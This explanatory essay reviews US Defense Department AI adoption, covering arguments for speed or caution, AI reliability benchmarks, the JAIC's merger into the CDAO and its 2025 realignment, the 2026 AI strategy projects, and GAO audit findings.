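In *From Our Foxhole*, James Long (2019) answered the commission's question about the AI workforce. Long was an Army infantry captain who had served with the United Nations Command in Korea. He argued that the Defense Department could ease its shortage of AI talent by using junior officers and enlisted troops as product managers. A product manager in a technology company turns users' problems into clear tasks and keeps the developers working on the most useful ones, which doesn't require writing code.

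He tried this in the spring and summer of 2019 with researchers at the University of Southern California, whose system combined human forecasts with machine learning. Participants estimated the chances of seven events happening by July 25, such as a third summit between Donald Trump and Kim Jong-un or a North Korean nuclear or long-range missile test. The team based its questions on the "priority information requirements" that Army units already use to decide what a commander needs to know, so that other units could copy the method.

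According to Long, forecasters became more accurate during the tournament, and the best ones used the system most. He gives no figures and had no comparison group. Some improvement was likely anyway, since predicting what will happen by July 25 gets easier as the date approaches. The more convincing lesson is that a soldier who knows the region is well placed to notice when a question no longer measures what a commander cares about. Several questions failed in this way on June 30, when Trump, Kim and South Korea's president met at the border between the Koreas. The meeting was the kind of event those questions were meant to predict, but it did not count under the definitions the team had written in April.

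Long argued that junior leaders needed training in product management and data science, direct contact with researchers, and permission to bring them their units' problems. They also needed fewer tools, because commanders were already overwhelmed by the number of systems they managed. He noted that Army Futures Command had few posts for junior people. Unlike Losito and Anderson, he wanted the JAIC or the services' AI centers to run the training and then send people back to their units. Keeping these people may be harder than training them. Fairbank (2026) argues in *The Army Built an AI Talent Pipeline* that the Army is losing the AI specialists it says it needs because of career obstacles.

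### The case for waiting

Morgan Plummer used military history to argue for patience. He is a former Army officer who works for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. His biography in *A policy gap is threatening the Pentagon’s AI innovation pipeline* (2026) shows that he also once ran the National Security Innovation Network, the Pentagon program where Long was a fellow. In late 2025 he wrote a series of four articles for Cogs of War:

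- **October:** *Four AI Policy Choices Policymakers Can’t Afford to Get Wrong* (2025) asks who should define trustworthy AI, how the government should use AI outside war, whether AI should improve the services or reshape them, and how far the Pentagon should depend on companies.
- **November:** *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* (2025) answers that the troops who use a system should define trust. The chief digital and AI officer would report to the secretary of defense and settle disputes, while units would get money and authority to test AI themselves.
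- **Early December:** *Operating AI in the Gray Zone* (2025) deals with rivalry short of war. Plummer would prohibit uses such as deepfake campaigns, restrict others such as sanctions enforcement, and freely permit defensive ones such as protecting power grids.
- **Late December:** *The Case for Caution* (2025) argues that the military should not yet reorganize itself around AI.

The four articles do not answer the question about companies, which became urgent in 2026 when Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI in domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

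Plummer's main cautionary example is the Pentomic Army of the 1950s. The Army expected to fight with small nuclear weapons, so it replaced its regiments with groups of five self-contained units, which could spread out and survive a nuclear strike. But the weapons proved politically unusable. The new units were too small for long battles, and commanders could not direct them well from scattered command posts. Plummer says the experiment took nearly a decade and left the Army less ready for real missions. He blames the delay on the Pentagon's budget process, but that cannot be right because the department introduced that process in the early 1960s, when the Army was already abandoning the design.

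In the early 2000s the Army began to redesign its forces again, this time around the automated and unmanned vehicles of a program called Future Combat Systems. The technology did not mature, and Plummer puts the cost of the canceled program at tens of billions of dollars. Future Combat Systems is a better parallel for AI than the Pentomic Army, which failed mainly because its planners misjudged what kind of war political leaders would fight. The Pentomic Army would have failed even with more mature weapons.

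While AI matures, Plummer wants the department to use it for intelligence analysis, logistics, training and office work. He also makes four proposals:

1. A readiness fund, with money for several years at a time, to replace old computer systems that cannot safely run advanced models.
2. Safety and security certification for every AI system the department buys, including tests against deception, jamming and cyberattack.
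3. An independent "red team" that tries to break any AI system before it enters a kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.
4. More field experiments, so that operators find the failures before the department commits to a purchase.

The last proposal is close to what Losito and Anderson wanted, and it connects the December essay to the November one. Otherwise the two essays are in tension. In November Plummer attacked slow, risk-averse buying and warned that bolder adversaries would seize the initiative. In December he thought the Pentagon's slowness might be protecting it from its own enthusiasm. He can hold both views if units get tools quickly while the services keep their existing structure, but certifying every AI system would slow the tools too.

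The list of safe uses also has a problem because it includes intelligence analysis, and AI analysis is already part of the kill chain. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), American forces in the Iran war used AI to synthesize intelligence, help prioritize targets and build strike packages.

### Who picked the cases

Each of these writers chose history that suited their argument. Kollars and Hodges picked a navy that hedged, and Plummer an army that committed too soon. Plummer's list even includes AirLand Battle, the Army's doctrine of the 1980s, which he calls arguably one of the most successful in modern American history. None of the writers tries the fairer test, which would be to list new technologies, record how quickly the military adopted each one, and only then look at the results.

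Cases of harmful delay are easy to find. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, points to early laser-guided bombs in Vietnam and the Navy's first attempts at networked battle management. Both were technically workable well before they were widely used, but long testing and disputes between the services delayed them.

Steckler adds a case from his own career. In 2006 an Army aviation brigade in Iraq paired drones with Apache helicopters, and the brigade's commander recalled that success rates rose from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. The Army did not build on this. From 2014 it used an aging drone, the Shadow, to provide extra surveillance for Apache crews. The Shadow took too long to launch and could not fly in weather that the Apache could, so some units left it behind when they deployed. The Army kept the program until 2025, and Steckler thinks it wasted a decade.

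The Shadow case also weakens the argument for trusting units. In 2021 the Army named Steckler's squadron its best aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to a pairing that did not work. Officers who reported success got promoted, and junior leaders had no good way to report bad news. Giving units more money and authority would not change this unless the Army also rewarded candor.

Steckler also mentions cases where haste did harm, including the M-16 rifle, which the military rushed to Vietnam and which often failed there, and untested body armor in the early 2000s. In *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) use the arrival of tanks and airplanes to warn that an army can either neglect a new technology or believe too much of what its sellers promise. Such examples help identify what can go wrong, but a commander can't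 use them to tell which mistake he is about to make.

### How brittle AI is now

Plummer's case therefore depends on whether AI is still as unreliable as he thought it was in December 2025. He wrote that language models state falsehoods with great confidence and that simple camouflage defeats computer vision. His example is a test in which marines hiding in a cardboard box approached an autonomous weapon undetected. He gives no date for the test, but the story was in print by early 2023, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2025. Steckler tells a similar story about a surveillance camera.

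Newer results are better for text than for images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than with text. The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had failed, so error rates on ordinary easy questions should be lower.

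*HumanSightBench*, another test from November 2026, found larger gaps in vision. No model it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got more than 27.5 percent of the counting questions right. Rewording a question can also still change whether a model gets it right. For the median model in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), 18 percent of correct answers to a set of school math problems became wrong under at least one rephrasing. The figure ranged from 8 to 82 percent across models, so a buyer's choice of model matters a great deal.

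Plummer's claim about vision therefore holds up well, but his claim about language models needs updating. Field conditions are also harsher than these tests, in which nobody was trying to hide. A small drone cannot carry the computers that run the best models, and Steckler reports that the top object detectors for such devices perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions.

But AI doesn't have to be perfect to be worth using in war. Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, although the strikes remained imprecise. Ukraine has cut its approval time for unmanned systems from a year or two to as little as two weeks. It can do so because the drones are cheap and still have human pilots, and troops stop using the ones that fail. The same approach would be reckless for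 a system that picks targets for expensive missiles, because a mistake could kill civilians before anyone notices the fault. Plummer's certification rule would be more workable if its requirements rose with the damage a system could do.

Some advocates of faster AI adoption accept the need for better testing. Scharre (2026), of the Center for a New American Security, wants the department to move faster and blames bureaucracy and military culture for the delays, but he also writes that the processes for assuring AI must catch up. In May 2025, however, the department ordered its testing office to cut its staff by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent, according to Steckler, which leaves few people to run the independent tests that Plummer proposed seven months later.

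## From the Joint AI Center to the Chief Digital and AI Office: what the record shows

In May 2021, Losito and Anderson urged the Defense Department to shrink the JAIC. Seven months later, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the department to merge it into a larger central office. War on the Rocks had published many arguments about the JAIC but published little about the merger, so the best sources on the merger are official memos, audits and commentary from other outlets.

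### Four offices into one

In her order of December 8, 2021, Hicks credited many parts of the department with progress on data and AI, but wrote that "stronger alignment and synchronization are needed". She created the post of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), whose office would open on February 1, 2022, and put three existing bodies under the new officer. Hicks added a fourth, the comptroller's analytics program, in the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022).

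| Body | What it did | Whom it answered to before |
|---|---|---|
| JAIC | Built AI tools and helped the services adopt AI | Deputy secretary |
| Chief Data Officer | Set rules for managing and sharing data | Chief information officer |
| Defense Digital Service | Sent small teams of technologists to solve specific problems, such as detecting drones | Secretary and deputy secretary |
| Advana | Gathered data from many systems and analyzed it | Comptroller |

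Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argued for the merger in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Two Cheers for the Department of Defense's New Data and Artificial Intelligence Leadership Initiative*. They said that preparing data is most of the work of training an algorithm, and that the department kept its data in databases not designed for sharing. The JAIC could not make the services cooperate, and it was torn between building algorithms itself and helping others build them. Horowitz and Kahn also cited the data company Govini, which counted at least 15 separate bodies in the department investing in AI or related technology.

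A second Council on Foreign Relations article, *Why DoD's New Approach to Data and Artificial Intelligence Should Enhance National Defense*, described the JAIC as too weak on policy to lead in that area and too weak technically to lead on algorithms. It also warned that, without an independent JAIC, later leaders who cared less about AI could let the work decline.

The merger gave Hicks a single official responsible for both AI and the data it needs, but it did not raise the JAIC's rank, because the center had reported to the deputy secretary since earlier in 2021. The new officer could claim access to any data in the department, buy technology, hire under special rules, request waivers from regulations, and go straight to Hicks if a service refused to cooperate. The first acting CDAO, John Sherman, kept his job as chief information officer, according to The Watch's *U.S. Defense Department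 moves closer to digital cohesion*, so he temporarily led both the JAIC's successor and the office that Congress had moved the JAIC out of.

### Who was in charge of AI ethics

In Defense One's *A To-Do List for the Pentagon's New AI Chief*, Brian Drake, who had been the Defense Intelligence Agency's first director of AI, gave a good example of the confusion. The department's data strategy made the Chief Data Officer responsible for all data ethics, while a separate memo gave the JAIC all oversight of AI ethics. The JAIC's ethics framework did not acknowledge the Chief Data Officer's instructions.

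Suppose a command wanted to train an algorithm on troops' medical records. The Chief Data Officer would decide whether the command could properly use the records, and the JAIC would decide whether the algorithm met its ethical principles. But these questions are hard to separate, since a gap in the records can make the algorithm unfair to the people missing from them. Drake wrote that nobody explained how to apply the JAIC's framework. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, eventually worked out a practical method.

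Drake thought that overlaps like this had led most services and agencies to develop AI on their own. Robert Work had complained about the same scattered projects and wanted a stronger center to fix them. If Drake is right, confusion at the center helped cause them.

Hicks began to fix the problem in February 2022, when the Department of Defense's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022) gave the CDAO the lead on responsible AI policy. The Chief Data Officer worked with the new office but, because of an earlier law, still reported through the chief information officer. The office's charter, the Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), made one person both CDAO and Chief Data Officer, with the lead on applying the department's AI ethics principles. Hicks had asked for a draft by June 1, 2022, but did not approve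 the charter until November 2024, almost three years after ordering the merger.

### The 2025 move

Under the charter, the CDAO reported directly to the secretary of defense, an arrangement that lasted nine months. On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg put the office under Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering. Feinberg wanted closer links between AI research and its use in operations, and clearer long-term funding for the main AI platforms. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) nevertheless calls the move "an effective demotion". It quotes Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, who said the force would hear a clear message that "this isn't a priority."

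Radha Plumb, a former CDAO, objected too. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, Plumb and Horowitz (2025) argued that the office existed to get AI out of the prototype stage, so a research office was the wrong place for it. They added that its policies and budgets would now go through an extra layer of bureaucracy. Their best example is a program to connect commanders across the services through shared data. Under the CDAO's leadership, the program had a first usable version in 18 months and was deployed globally six months later. Plumb was defending an office she had run, and the example does not show that the same team would have been slower under Michael.

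Andrew Mapes, then the CDAO's acting principal deputy, disagreed in May 2026. He said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had made AI more prominent and "freed us up to move much more quickly". For instance, the office no longer had to maintain its own business office. Mapes was also defending his own organization, and he gave no delivery times from before and after the move. A fair comparison would be difficult anyway, because many senior leaders and technical staff had left since the start of the second Trump administration, as MeriTalk reported.

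The Defense Innovation Unit offers the critics a useful precedent. It once reported to the undersecretary for research and engineering, which senior officials reportedly said had "impeded its influence". Congress later required its director to report directly to the secretary. But Shanahan's fear that the department would stop treating AI as a priority has not come true. Five months after the move, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the CDAO the leading role in his AI strategy.

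### Seven projects and a new name

In his strategy memo of January 9 (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth told the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, lists the strategy's main tools as seven "Pace-Setting Projects", orders to share data, and a "model parity" rule meant to bring new commercial models into the department within 30 days of their public release. The table combines descriptions of the projects from Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI* with the results the CDAO listed in its own history.

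| Project | Purpose | Results listed by the office in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | New ways of fighting with and against AI | Drone capabilities went from development to trained operators in 90 days |
| Agent Network | AI agents for battle management, from planning to strikes | Launched with Indo-Pacific Command; first targeting agents due within a year |
| Ender's Foundry | AI-enabled simulation | None |
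| Open Arsenal | Turning intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" | None |
| Project Grant | Changing how the department deters adversaries | None |
| GenAI.mil | Commercial language models for all personnel | 1 million users and nearly 40 million prompts |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents for office work | None |

Each project has one accountable leader, which is a sensible response to years of overlapping authority. These leaders must show their progress every month to the deputy secretary and the undersecretary, with first demonstrations due in July 2026, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). MeriTalk's *Pentagon Unveils AI Acceleration Strategy* reports that the department will judge success by speed, usage and operational impact. Operational impact is much harder to measure than speed and usage because it requires estimating what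 would have happened without the AI.

A separate memo addressed the old problem of access to data. The CDAO had had authority to access all the department's data since 2022. Hegseth now required anyone who refused a CDAO request to justify the refusal to Michael within seven days. Michael would then resolve the dispute or take it to the deputy secretary. The rule would hardly have been necessary if the services had been sharing their data freely. It also gives the CDAO a practical reason to value Michael as its new boss, because he can press the services on its behalf.

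Two former JAIC directors were wary of the wider reorganization, which also brought the Defense Innovation Unit under Michael's supervision. Shanahan liked the reasons for it but told Breaking Defense that it made the divisions between Michael's office, the CDAO and other technology offices less clear. He wondered where a company with a good idea was supposed to go. Michael Groen, his successor, agreed and looked forward to the department writing code instead of "writing org charts."

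On November 13, 2026, the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). In September, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The office's programs and contracts continue as before, and the new name does not mean that it has built or bought a superintelligent system.

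However, the office has become harder to follow from outside. Its leadership page named nine people in September but now lists only Mapes and the office's chief, Cameron Stanley, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). An anonymous source told Vincent that Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer directed the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI platform for command and intelligence, and that several other senior posts were empty. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was running Maven. This is a bad sign for a strategy that relies on a single accountable leader for each project.

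### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined the department's AI work several times. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), its auditors surveyed the whole department, interviewed officials and reviewed nine AI strategies and plans. The strategies and plans did not fully describe the resources needed or the risks of adopting AI, and the department's first inventory of AI projects left out classified work. GAO made seven recommendations and is satisfied that the department has carried out six.

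In the remaining one, GAO asked for guidance defining the roles of the services and other organizations that work together on AI. The CDAO's charter covers its own role, but a companion directive was supposed to cover everyone else's. The department had still not issued that directive when Feinberg moved the office, and the charter then needed rewriting as well. In August 2026 officials told GAO that they expected to finish both by April 2027, more than five years after the merger. The delay is a drawback of the reorganization, even if Mapes is right that his own staff now work faster.

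GAO also reported in June 2023 that the department had no common guidance for acquiring AI, although it planned to spend billions of dollars, and warned that this "fragmented approach" risked waste, according to Inside Defense. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies, including four at the Defense Department, which auditors picked partly from a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials involved.

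Officials from the Army's Project Linchpin told the auditors that AI does not fit the usual pattern of developing a system for five years and then maintaining it. Staff on the Maven program at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency held a two-day meeting on data rights and still wanted more training. None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases, and officials explained that their policies did not require it. GAO acknowledges that the sample is too small to represent all Pentagon AI buying, but that last finding comes from the department's policy, so it doesn't depend on which four purchases the auditors chose. A team negotiating its first AI contract may therefore repeat another team's mistake.

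### Was the department AI-ready by 2025?

The commission's 2025 goal covered infrastructure, the workforce and buying, but the commission left the department to set its own measures, so there is no single test of whether the department met the goal.

The department did worst on the workforce, which the commission had considered the greatest obstacle. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the department could not fully identify who was in its AI workforce or which jobs needed AI skills, and could not forecast how many specialists it would need. In August 2024 the department planned to label the relevant jobs in its personnel systems by September 2026, which was after the commission's deadline. It said it needed more money to do everything GAO had asked. As of September 2025, it had given GAO no further update.

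Progress on infrastructure was uneven. The department had moved key parts of the JAIC's shared platform, the Joint Common Foundation, into Advana by January 2023 and had stopped supporting the foundation by September 2025. Advana began to strain under its many users and purposes, and Hegseth split it into three in January 2026. The department did launch GenAI.mil for about three million personnel in December 2025, weeks before the deadline. Efforts to speed up buying also came late, with Hegseth announcing his acquisition overhaul only in November 2025.

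The department therefore missed the goal, although it had much more AI in use than in 2021. Plumb and Horowitz wrote in August 2025 that it was still stuck in "experimentation mode" with its new contracts for commercial models. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Michael, whose control of the CDAO Plumb and Horowitz opposed, has also said that the department historically used too little AI. Each side had a reason to describe the situation as urgent, but they agree on this, and the audits support them.

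### Wide use and proven benefit

The Maven Smart System is the clearest case of AI in wide military use. The data analysis company Palantir built it. Vincent reports that the system's use has surged across the military in 2026. One reason is that the department's leaders ordered it converted into a program of record. American forces also relied on AI to plan strikes in the Iran war.

It is less clear how much this helped. Steckler's figures, which come from an official, show a rise from fewer than 100 targets a day to 5,000. They measure the speed of the work, but not how many of the targets were correct or worth striking. A more informative test would give two planning teams the same intelligence, let only one use Maven, and compare how long they took and how many targets they missed or misidentified.

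GenAI.mil's figures have a similar weakness. A million users is about a third of everyone eligible, which is impressive for a new tool. But 40 million prompts is only about 40 per user, so many people may have tried it a few times and stopped. Neither figure measures whether the answers were right or saved time.

The evidence for the War Data Platform, the part of Advana that kept its general data, is better but narrow. Newsroom America reported that auditors gave the platform a clean opinion on its financial controls in September 2026. For this type of opinion, auditors test whether the controls worked over a period of time. The result is good evidence that the platform handles financial data properly, but it is not evidence of its value in combat.

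### The forecast about 2025

Losito and Anderson foresaw that 2025 would bring either more platitudes or real feedback from commanders. The first outcome fits better, judging by Plumb and Horowitz's account of promising pilots that never spread. The most striking reports from combat came a year later, in the Iran war, and the targeting figures came from an official rather than a field commander.

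The essay's larger warning, of an AI winter, has not come true. In July 2025 the department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies, and in 2026 it made AI central to its plans. Commercial language models probably explain much of this. ChatGPT appeared 18 months after the essay and gave the department a product it could buy and its staff could use immediately.

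Their advice to put developers and troops together was more successful. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology developers, and the CDAO says its work with Special Operations Command took new drone capabilities from development to trained operators in 90 days. If that figure is accurate, it supports their view of how to develop military AI, but the project came from the kind of central office they wanted to shrink.
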